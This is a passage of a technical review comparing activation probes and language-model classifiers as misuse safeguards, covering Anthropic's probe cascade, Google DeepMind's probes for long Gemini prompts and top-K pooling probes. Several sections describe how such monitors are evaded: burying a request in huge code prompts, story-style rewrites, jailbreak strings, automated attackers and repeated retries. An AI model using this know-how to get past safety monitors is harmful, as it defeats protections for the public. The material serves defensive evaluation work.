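The likely reason is that the probe makes different mistakes. The probe's and the Haiku 4.5 classifier's rankings of the attacks were less alike than those of the two text classifiers. The team chose the weights for the average using the same attacks they reported results on, which tends to make a combination look better than it is. But equal weights worked almost as well, so the effect probably isn't large.

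The final system uses the probe twice. The probe screens every exchange, this time reading the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The classifier's score therefore doesn't simply replace the probe's. If the probe scores an exchange 3 and the classifier scores it −3, the final score is 0.3, which is still slightly on the harmful side.

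In tests on the recorded attacks, a cascade like this stopped more attacks than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone while using about one hundredth of the computation. The saving was smaller on real traffic because the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

That still cut the system's compute to about an eighth of what the cascade of two text classifiers used, a saving that follows almost exactly from the cascade's own figures. The cascade used 27.8% as much compute as the original pair of classifiers, and its first stage accounted for 77% of that. Removing the first stage leaves 6.4%, and passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% reduces this to 3.5%, the figure that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

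Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Cost relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | Share of traffic refused |
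|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on only one case, which is weak evidence. Under the same simple assumptions as before, a system as vulnerable as the original pair would do this well about 15% of the time, and one as vulnerable as the cascade of text classifiers would do so about half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions during testing. There is strong evidence that the probe greatly reduced the computation the system needs, but the evidence that it also made the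 system harder to break comes mostly from the recorded attacks.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence what Claude writes more easily than its internal activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had raised the opposite concern a year earlier. The attackers' results can't show which view is right, because the attackers faced the probe and the text classifier together.

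### Which system the refusal and cost figures describe

The cascade of two text classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.036% in its first week on real traffic. The rate was slightly higher, at 0.05%, for the final system, which uses the probe for screening, but the two measurements cover different periods and models.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without blocking anything. It counts every exchange the system would have refused, including any that really were harmful, so the false-positive rate could be lower. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe sent to the exchange classifier would have been refused.

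Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, measured against the 0.38% in the first paper. But the older pair of classifiers in the table refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that version is about 32%.

The added compute is also measured against two baselines. The 3.5% in the table is relative to the compute used by the older classifiers. Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% is relative to the compute used by the main model, and assumes that the final system is monitoring Claude Opus 4 traffic. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5% of the first paper's 23.7% is about 0.8%. If the main model used less compute, the same classifier would make up a larger share of the total.

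### What Anthropic used in 2026

Anthropic soon applied the same design to computer security. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was introducing probes to detect cyber misuse while Claude generated responses, and expected this to cause some friction for legitimate security researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and passes suspicious cases to a fine-tuned language model.

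Anthropic has given less detail about its biology safeguards. The system card states that all of Anthropic's recent frontier models have classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological use, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes Fable 5's classifiers as smaller AI systems trained from a constitution. Neither document specifies whether a probe does the first screening for biology.

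When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the user now gets an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 5 instead of a refusal. This makes false alarms less disruptive, and Anthropic accepted many more of them. It released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier. According to its August announcement, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

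Anthropic also blocks some harmless cyber requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The 0.05% refusal rate from Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't be used to estimate how often Fable 5's classifiers intervene.

Newer tests suggest that bug bounties underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the company had tested an automated attacker against three generations of its biology classifiers. On eight questions for each generation, the attacker matched the best human submission once and beat it the other 23 times. It needed one to two days, while the human attackers had weeks or months. The comparison doesn't show how complete the best answers were, so it isn't evidence that the automated attacker found a universal jailbreak.

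The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not run its bioweapon classifiers on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, although it had first released models with them in May 2025. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026.

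## Google DeepMind's probes for very long Gemini prompts

Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A user can fill such a prompt with code and put a single request for help with a cyber-attack somewhere in it. Training on prompts of that length is slow and expensive, so Kramár and colleagues trained nearly all their probes on short prompts and looked for a pooling rule that would work on very long ones.

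Google DeepMind's probes monitor only what users send to Gemini, not its replies. The team didn't test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a reply, so the study can't show how early a probe detects harm. Its results show how pooling rules behave when a text is far longer than anything in the training data, which can also happen with long conversations.

### Short prompts for training, long prompts for testing

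The training data included 1,928 short attack prompts (fewer than 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and only 41 attacks over several turns. Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks.

To make long attack prompts, the team took other harmful requests and had Gemini recall GitHub repositories with related code. They filled each prompt almost to the maximum length with that code and put the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They built the long harmless prompts in much the same way from ordinary coding questions. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

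This setup tests whether a probe can find a plain request in an enormous amount of code, but not whether it can detect harm spread thinly over a long session. It also leaves out long, harmless prompts about security, such as those containing a company's own tools for testing its defences, so a security team might get more false alarms than the results on long prompts suggest.

Most of the probes are slightly more complex than a linear probe. They first pass each token's activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. Several heads, usually ten, then score the output, and the designs differ mainly in how they pool those scores.

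### Attention pooling missed most of the long attacks

The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 87.88% of long ones, only slightly better than the linear probe with mean pooling, which missed 99% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, which would mean the attention probe missed 203 of them.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts and missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. Yet they introduce their new designs by stating that attention probes suffer from "overtriggering" on long prompts, which means flagging too many harmless ones. Dilution, which they also mention, fits the results much better.

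Training on short prompts doesn't prepare an attention probe for very long ones. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens and needs to get half of the total attention weight. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each of the request's tokens needs 9 times the weight of a harmless token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each needs about 9,000 times the weight. A probe can learn a difference that large, but training on short prompts doesn't require it to.

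When the team included long prompts in the training data, the attention probe missed only 1.34% of the long attacks and flagged 1.17% of the long harmless prompts. But training became 22 times as expensive, and the activations no longer fitted into the accelerators' memory, so the team had to build a system that kept moving them in and out. A company could probably afford this for one finished probe, but it is much harder to afford when researchers train 100 versions of every design, as this team did.

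### MultiMax takes the highest score for each head

The first new design, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

S = Σ_h max_t (v_h · y_t)

Here y_t is the small network's output for token t, and v_h is the list of weights for head h. Each head takes its highest token score from anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds up these maximums. Padding can't lower them. The trained MultiMax probe missed one of the 231 long attacks, or 0.4%.

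However, MultiMax flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% of the short ones. The maximum score across tokens tends to rise with the length of the text, and adding up the heads' maximums can make this worse, because they may come from different tokens. Suppose a harmless token scores 2 on one head and −2 on another, while a token in a different file scores −2 and 2. Each token's scores add up to 0, but MultiMax adds each head's maximum of 2 and gets 4.

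More heads create more opportunities for this, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. That number may exaggerate the effect of adding heads, since MultiMax results vary a lot between training runs.

The team also trained a probe with attention pooling and switched it to MultiMax only after training. It caught every long attack but flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts. These false positives probably occur because attention training lets a harmless token have a high score as long as its attention weight is low. McKenzie and colleagues' probe, for example, gave the word "jammer" a high score but a low weight. MultiMax ignores the attention weights, so the high scores of harmless tokens count.

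### Rolling attention averages ten tokens at a time

The design that the team selected for further experiments combines attention with a window. For one head, with z_j as the token score and a_j as the attention score, it calculates:

A_t = Σ e^(a_j) z_j / Σ e^(a_j), summing over the ten tokens ending at t

S = max_t A_t

A harmful token now shares weight with at most nine others, so the remaining 900,000 tokens can't dilute it. Averaging also makes a single high score less likely to cause a false alarm. The probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts. It missed six more attacks than MultiMax but raised 53 fewer false alarms.

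| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, largest EMA | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention, switched to MultiMax after training | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
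| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Rolling attention gives less protection against single alarming words than a plain average over the same window. In exchange A, the earlier harmless conversation with one alarming word, a four-token window containing that word has scores of 5, −3, −3 and −3, and their plain average is −1. But if the alarming word has an attention score of 3 and the others have 0, it gets 20 times the weight of each other token, and the weighted average is 3.96. The window helps only if the probe hasn't learned to give alarming words most of the weight.

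Plain attention did slightly better than rolling attention across a dozen other tasks, such as judging ethical statements and sorting news, where the training and test examples came from the same source. The window therefore seems worth using mainly when a monitor will be used on texts much longer than those it was trained on.

### Comparison with prompted Gemini models

The competing monitors were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each received the user's prompt with fixed instructions and returned a verdict. The team tried eight other sets of instructions, but none reduced both false alarms and misses.

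To rank the monitors, Kramár and colleagues combined nine error rates into one weighted test error. Their published totals match this formula:

E = (50F + 5M + 2D) / 57

F is the average share of ordinary harmless prompts flagged, with the short and long sets weighted equally. M is the average share of attacks missed across five kinds: short, long, multi-turn, known jailbreaks and attacks that a model has rewritten. D is the average share of difficult harmless prompts flagged. These prompts are about security and resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers carried out a famous breach.

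| Monitor | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged (F) | Attacks missed (M) | Difficult harmless prompts flagged (D) | Weighted error (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 11.5% | 16.9% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 19.0% | 9.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.9% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 1.0% | 16.5% | 9.1% | 2.64% |
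| Attention probe | 0.2% | 35.9% | 6.7% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5% | 29.3% | 20.1% | 3.71% |

The large weight on ordinary prompts makes sense for a service with few attackers, but it also lets a monitor score well while missing most long attacks. Missing every long attack instead of none adds as much to the error as flagging four more of every hundred long harmless prompts. This is why the plain attention probe, which misses 88% of the long attacks, has a lower total error than MultiMax's 5.35%, even though MultiMax misses almost none.

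The selected probe does somewhat worse than Flash and Pro and clearly better than Flash Lite, and it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model. The paper claims in one passage that a variant of the rolling attention probe outperforms all the language models, but in its own results that variant has an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's and Pro's.

The error bars are too wide for a firm ranking of the best monitors. The selected probe flagged 10 of the 812 long harmless prompts and Flash flagged 6, and that difference of four accounts for about a third of the gap between their totals. The error bars also measure different things. A probe's error bars show how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while a language model's show only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts.

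The results support the weaker conclusion that a good probe performs in roughly the same range as Flash and Pro. The evidence that rolling attention beats the older probes is stronger. When the team resampled its training runs, the selected design had a lower error than plain attention more than 99% of the time.

The ranking also depends on how much a missed attack counts. The team originally gave misses a weight of 1. With that weight and new thresholds, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Part of the probe's advantage comes from its adjustable threshold, since the prompted models' verdicts stayed the same. The team raised the weight to 5 because the probes were missing far too many attacks. The selected probe, for example, missed 70% of the rewritten ones.

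Josh Engels, one of the researchers, writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a language model is the right choice for most classification tasks, and gives efficiency as one reason to use a probe instead. These results are consistent with that view.

### Attacks that build up over several turns

Attackers can also start with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become more explicit over several turns. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, Pro missed 20.85%, and Flash missed 13.51%.

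Flash's advantage comes partly from flagging more readily. It also flagged 19.67% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11.48% for the probe and 13.11% for Pro. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations, so the difference between Flash and the probe would be five conversations.

Some probes missed far fewer multi-turn attacks, but only because they flagged most long discussions of security. The linear probe with the largest EMA missed only 5.41% of the attacks but flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations. Judged on the attacks alone, it would look like one of the best monitors in the study.

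Changing the pooling rule doesn't seem to be enough, since even the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29.34% of the multi-turn attacks. The ten-token window may not be the obstacle either, because the activations inside it can carry information from earlier turns. The training data is a more obvious weakness, since it includes only 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data, but they don't report how much a larger set of multi-turn attacks would help.

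### A cascade with two thresholds

The team also combined the probe with a language model, Flash, in a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and treats it as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. Flash decides only the cases in between.

This differs from Anthropic's system, where every prompt the probe flags gets a second check. Here, a high enough probe score triggers an alarm without one. That saves computation, but Flash can't correct the false alarms with the highest scores.

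To find good thresholds, the team started from a hypothetical setup in which Flash classifies every prompt. They then moved prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, labeling the lowest-scoring ones harmless and the highest-scoring ones attacks. At each step, they chose the end that added the least error per Flash call avoided. Error can fall during this process because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

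The cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Its error was lower than that of either monitor alone, and it cost roughly one fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. Sending more prompts to Flash increased the error. Cascades that used Flash also did better than those that used Pro at every level of spending, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

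The saving is large, but the cost figure is hard to reconcile with the share of prompts deferred. If the deferred prompts were of average length, judging 8% of them would cost about one twelfth as much as judging all of them. The deferred prompts may have been shorter than average, but the paper doesn't report this. One of its appendices also gives a different share, about 3%.

The cascade's accuracy gain is less certain than its cost saving. The team picked the best amount of deferral using test results, which tends to make a system look slightly better than it is, and the error bars of most of the combinations overlap. A developer could reasonably adopt the cascade for the saving alone, since it makes Flash much cheaper to use.

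### Architecture search and random seeds

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that take maximums, much like MultiMax. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe. The search used some long prompts to score its designs, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle long prompts without any exposure to them. A probe's performance also depends on its random starting values, or seeds. Picking the best of 100 seeds on validation data typically lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points, while the choice of design made more than ten times as much difference.

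### Rewritten attacks still got through

The team then tested disguised attacks, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each short attack as a story that naturally included the request. To check that the rewriting hadn't made the request harmless, a judging model compared Gemini's answer with the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the other version's.

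The selected probe and Flash each missed 8.58% of the original attacks. After the rewriting, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, such as adding a string of characters that researchers had found to weaken refusals, missing 2.41% while Flash missed 8.74%.

Anthropic's tests did not settle whether probes are easier or harder to fool than text classifiers. These results suggest that it depends on how the attack is disguised. Adding known jailbreaks made attacks easier for the probe to catch, perhaps because the added text is itself suspicious. A story changes the wording and apparent purpose of the whole request, and the probe did much worse than Flash on requests disguised this way.

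Attackers could succeed with a simple method. The team first gave the attacking model up to ten turns, with feedback on whether each attempt got past the monitor and produced a harmful answer. This worked no better than repeating the first turn from scratch. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can retry. If every request had the same independent 26% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The true average would be lower, because some requests are harder to disguise than others, but catching most attempts is clearly not enough when a user can keep trying. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence, and suggest that other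 strategies that act on the user might complement them.

### Probes in newer Gemini models

The study informed the probes that Google put into its public Gemini products, but the paper doesn't specify which design Google deployed or how often the probes flag real users. It is also unclear whether Google's newer models use the same approach. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has chapters on safeguards that operate while the model is in use and on how well its cybersecurity safeguards withstand jailbreaks, but the chapter titles don't indicate whether those safeguards include probes.

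## False alarms from technical vocabulary in chemical and biological conversations

The probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues flagged harmless scientific requests more often than text classifiers did. In April 2026, He and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that probe at Anthropic, proposed a new way to train probes, meant to reduce these false alarms. They compared it with probes that pool over the whole exchange, older window-based probes, and fine-tuned language models, making theirs the most direct comparison of these methods.

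### Why one word can decide the verdict

According to He and colleagues, the false alarms come from the way existing methods combine token scores. Softmax pooling, taking the maximum and the softmax-weighted loss all let a few high-scoring tokens dominate. In one of their examples, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" would be a believable name for a fictional disease, and the probe built by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues raises an alarm. A lack of harmless training data can't fully explain this, He and colleagues argue, because that probe's training data already included a lot of harmless science.

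Pooling can't fully explain the false alarms either. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that read only the last token of a prompt, so no word could dominate through pooling. The probes still flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest test set, which are questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

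Wang and colleagues also replaced the dangerous part of harmful prompts, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63 and 92% of the edited prompts as harmful. When they rephrased these prompts without changing their harmless meaning, the probes classified more than 80% of them correctly. The probes evidently learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests as well as their vocabulary.

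*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10, meaning the probes then usually scored harmful prompts lower than harmless ones. A different pooling rule may reduce the influence of a misleading word, but the training data also has to be hard to classify by vocabulary alone.

### Averaging the eight highest windows

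He and colleagues start with the same 16-token windows as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. If m_t is the mean token score in the window ending at token t, top-K pooling averages the K highest window means:

S = (m_(1) + m_(2) + … + m_(K)) / K

Here m_(1) is the highest window mean, m_(2) the second highest, and so on. The team uses K = 8. Training applies the usual penalty once, to S, using the label of the whole exchange. The penalty is low when a harmful exchange has several high-scoring windows, or when even the highest-scoring windows in a harmless exchange have low scores.

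With windows of four tokens and K = 2, the calculation for the two earlier example exchanges is:

| Exchange | Window means in order | Average of the two highest |
|---|---|---|
| A (harmless, one alarming word) | −1, −1, −1, −3, −3 | −1 |
| B (turns harmful halfway) | −3, −1.875, −0.75, 0.375, 1.5 | 0.94 |

Averaging two windows classifies both exchanges correctly at a threshold of 0, but so does taking only the highest window, which gives the harmless exchange −1 and the harmful one 1.5. Averaging lowers the harmful exchange's score and leaves the harmless one's unchanged.

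This happens because the windows overlap. The alarming word in A is in three windows, so it can fill the top two places. In a longer text with 16-token windows, one word is in 16 windows and can fill all eight places. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, so top-K pooling doesn't require evidence from separate parts of the conversation, although He and colleagues describe it as doing so. They found that K = 4 and K = 16 both worked less well than K = 8.

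The team uses top-K pooling only during training and switches to an exponential moving average (EMA) when the probe is running, so any benefit from the pooling must come mainly from how it changes the token scores during training.

Top-K pooling may help by giving no weight to the harmless passages in a harmful exchange, a benefit that has little to do with single words. Suppose such an exchange has 3,000 tokens, with eight windows that score 3 and 2,977 that score −3. Under the softmax-weighted loss at temperature 1, each high window has about 400 times the weight of a low one, but the low windows together still get 48% of the weight. Training would then penalise the probe heavily for scoring harmless passages as harmless. The softmax-weighted loss can reach a similar result to top-K pooling if the probe learns to score harmless passages much lower, so the advantage may shrink during training.

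Top-K pooling could also work on an unfinished exchange. Once K windows exist, each new window either leaves the top K unchanged or replaces the lowest of them and raises the average. From then on the pooled score never falls, so an alarm is final, as it is with the maximum. With 16-token windows and K = 8, the eighth window is complete at token 23. In exchange B, with the smaller settings, the scores after tokens 5, 6, 7 and 8 are −2.44, −1.31, −0.19 and 0.94. The alarm comes at token 8, one token later than it would with only the highest window.

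### A variance penalty for harmless exchanges

The second change penalises uneven scores. It gives each window a weight that rises with its score, then calculates a weighted mean μ and a weighted variance V:

p_t = σ(m_t / 2)

μ = Σ p_t m_t / Σ p_t

V = Σ p_t (m_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

For a harmless exchange, training adds 0.01 × V to the top-K penalty. For a harmful exchange, it adds nothing.

With four-token windows, V is 0.74 for exchange A and 2.12 for exchange B. In A, the variance comes entirely from one misleading word, and training can reduce it by lowering that word's score. In B, the scores should vary, because the conversation starts harmlessly and then turns harmful. Penalising that variance would push the probe to score both halves alike.

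He and colleagues give a related reason for the restriction. A harmful exchange may contain a request in one place and further details much later, and the penalty could weaken those separate signals. When they applied the penalty to all exchanges in their chemistry experiments, top-K pooling did no better on Llama than it had without the penalty, and slightly worse on the other two models.

They describe the penalty as encouraging neighbouring windows to agree, but the formula ignores the order of the windows, so shuffling them would leave V unchanged. It penalises any differences between the scores of suspicious windows. A harmless conversation in which every window scored 1.5 would have zero variance but would still raise a false alarm.

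The penalty is also small, adding about 0.007 to a top-K penalty of 0.31 for A. It matters more when a word scores far above the rest, because variance grows with the square of the difference.

### Training and test conversations

The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, the team trained linear probes that read all layers at once, and fine-tuned a copy of the model as a text classifier.

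The biology training data came from Anthropic and contained attacks that hide a request in fragments or disguise the reply. There are two main biology test sets. The first combines about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking Anthropic's systems with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The second, Bio-Conv, is an internal collection of harmful and harmless conversations about biology. It is harder because a probe can't do well just by recognising the topic.

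The team used language models to generate the training data for chemistry. One model split a set of rules about chemical weapons into individual rules and invented experts and amateurs who might ask questions. The team combined these rules and people with situations such as role-play or an appeal to authority. For each combination, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 without safety training wrote one harmful request and one harmless question on a related topic.

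The chemistry tests use seven harmless sets and 895 harmful examples from people attacking Anthropic's systems. The harmless sets include university and school exam questions, specialised chemistry problems, 895 WildChat messages about chemistry and 974 WildChat messages about other subjects. One of the seven, SmolInstruct, has only 50 examples, so one false alarm there means a false-positive rate of 2%, but it counts as much as each of the others in the average.

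For general conversations, He and colleagues reused McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes training data and six test sets. These texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the chemical and biological exchanges.

### The probe compared with a fine-tuned classifier

He and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. These are the log-space AUROC results for Llama 3.1 8B, which measure average recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%:

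| Domain | New probe | LoRA classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82.15% | 82.40% |
| Chemistry | 76.33% | 66.39% |
| General high-stakes conversations | 66.50% | 74.00% |

The probe is about as good as the classifier in biology, better in chemistry and worse in general conversations. The size of its lead in chemistry is unclear, because the paper's detailed results for the same probe average 81.68% instead of 76.33%.

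The probe has about 262,000 parameters, while LoRA adds about 90 million to the classifier, or 344 times as many. The difference in the compute needed to run them is much larger, because the classifier also has to run its other 8 billion parameters.

The chemistry result may reflect how well each method handles a change of data more than how well it recognises dangerous chemistry. Both were trained on synthetic single requests and then tested on attacks written by people. A fine-tuned model has far more freedom than a probe to learn quirks of the synthetic texts. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights gave worse results than LoRA in every domain, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A classifier trained on more realistic exchanges might do much better.

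In the biology results, the size of the new probe's improvement over the probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues depends on the measure. AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, but log-space AUROC rose from 65.35% to 82.15%. He and colleagues also report a 35.55% gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. They probably mean percentage points, since the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is the difference between the two scores.

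### Where pooling over the whole exchange works better

These are averages of the log-space AUROC results for the individual chemistry and general test sets:

| Probe | Chemistry, Llama | Chemistry, Qwen | General, Llama | General, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.7% | 48.8% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Softmax | 67.0% | 63.6% | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| Attention | 75.1% | 66.5% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Rolling attention | 70.2% | 68.0% | 62.8% | 60.1% |
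| Windows with softmax-weighted loss | 78.9% | 73.4% | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| Top-K with variance penalty | 81.7% | 76.2% | 66.5% | 67.2% |

The first three probes pool over the whole exchange, and the last three use windows. In general conversations, all three whole-exchange probes beat all three windowed probes. He and colleagues state that the new probe trails the best alternative there by at most 1.4 percentage points, but in these averages it trails the attention probe by 3.2 points on Llama and 2.4 points on Qwen.

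In chemistry, the new probe performs best on both models. Windows in general help less consistently, since attention over the whole exchange beats rolling attention on Llama.

The results on Bio-Conv are also mixed. With Llama, the new probe scored 68.3%, softmax pooling over the whole exchange came second with 53.5%, and rolling attention scored 19.6%. With Gemma, the new probe scored 74.0%, softmax pooling 73.1%, attention 32.1%, and mean pooling 26.1%.

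Mean pooling did much worse than softmax pooling, which fits poorly with the diagnosis that He and colleagues start from. Under that diagnosis, softmax pooling should be especially prone to false alarms from single words, and mean pooling the least prone. A probe apparently has to respond to local peaks, and the difficulty is learning which of them indicate harm.

### Is the length of the conversation the reason?

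He and colleagues suggest that windowed probes do worse on the general datasets because the conversations are shorter and the labels rest on a loose definition. They didn't vary length while keeping the subject and labels the same. The six datasets differ in length, however, so they allow a rough test. The full-sequence columns give the best result among mean, softmax and attention pooling:

| Test set | Average tokens | Full-sequence, Llama | New probe, Llama | Full-sequence, Qwen | New probe, Qwen |
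|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Redteaming | 23 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 34.4% | 27.2% |
| Mental Health | 170 | 79.9% | 72.9% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 276 | 77.5% | 74.3% | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| MTS Dialog | 328 | 98.4% | 91.1% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| MT Samples | 785 | 90.3% | 79.9% | 90.7% | 81.0% |
| ToolACE | 804 | 50.7% | 55.6% | 55.1% | 57.3% |

Choosing the best of three methods for each set favours full-sequence pooling, but length alone still doesn't explain the pattern. MT Samples and ToolACE have almost the same average length, but the new probe has its largest deficit on MT Samples and its only lead on ToolACE.

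The difference may depend more on where the evidence appears in the text. In MT Samples, a dataset of doctors' reports, medical details throughout the text can indicate high stakes. In ToolACE, a single tool call may determine the stakes, and averaging can hide it. But these are only two datasets, and they differ in other ways.

Label quality also affects the scores. McKenzie and colleagues call the judgement of stakes in Aya Redteaming "particularly fuzzy", and no probe scores above 35% on that dataset with Llama or Qwen. But poor labels would lower every method's score, and they don't explain why the classifier reaches 74.00% on the general datasets while the new probe reaches only 66.50%.

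Text length may also affect the chemistry results, regardless of content. The harmful examples are jailbreak attempts, which can be long, while the harmless exam questions are usually short. Since longer texts tend to have higher maximum scores, this difference would help windowed probes separate the two groups. A fairer test would put the same harmful and harmless requests into conversations of several lengths.

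### What each change contributed

The ablation, which adds the changes one at a time, shows that top-K pooling contributed most of the gain. These are the log-space AUROC results:

| Training method | Biology, Llama | Biology, Qwen | Chemistry, Llama | Chemistry, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.35% | 60.87% | 78.93% | 73.45% |
| Top-K | 78.83% | 77.72% | 80.96% | 75.52% |
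| Top-K with variance penalty | 82.15% | 80.47% | 81.68% | 76.22% |

The gains are large in biology and small in chemistry. On Llama, the chemistry results for top-K vary between training runs by about as much as the gain. The chemistry gain is clearer on Qwen and holds for the larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, where the new probe beats the softmax-weighted one by about 3.5 points.

It is less clear that the new method fixes the vocabulary problem. The two WildChat sets in the chemistry tests help check this, because they share the same harmful examples and both take their harmless messages from ordinary users. With Llama, the older window probe scores 83.7% when the harmless messages are about other subjects and 63.9% when they are about chemistry. The new probe does better on both sets, at 87.6% and 68.0%, but its score still drops by almost 20 points on the chemistry messages.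 With Qwen, the drop shrinks only from 18.8 to 16.9 points.

Technical terms don't always cause false alarms, though. When the harmless examples are science exam questions from MMLU, the new probe scores 99.9% on both models. Exam questions look quite unlike requests for help with a weapon, but a WildChat message may have both the vocabulary and the form of a harmful request.

The team also tested alarming words directly. They had a language model put 64 terms related to biological weapons into harmless requests, such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. A second model then removed any request that seemed at all suspicious, leaving 448.

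Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new probe beat the older window probe by 1.53 AUROC points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen, but ranked second on both models. The fine-tuned classifier's performance dropped by a similar amount. A classifier that reads the whole text can therefore still rely on keywords if they predict the labels in its training data.

### Reading what each layer adds

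Another way to improve a probe is to read different activations. Each layer of these models has two main parts, attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that processes each token separately. As *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes, both parts add their outputs to the residual stream:

x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

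Most probes read x_ℓ, the residual stream entering layer ℓ. He and colleagues also tried the attention output, a_ℓ, and the MLP output, m_ℓ.

In chemistry, MLP outputs worked best on all three models. Using them instead of the residual stream raised the new probe's log-space AUROC by 12 points on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen and 10.9 on Gemma. In biology, attention outputs worked best on Llama and Gemma, with gains of 1.5 and 2.4 points over the residual stream, and MLP outputs worked best on Qwen, with a gain of 3.6.

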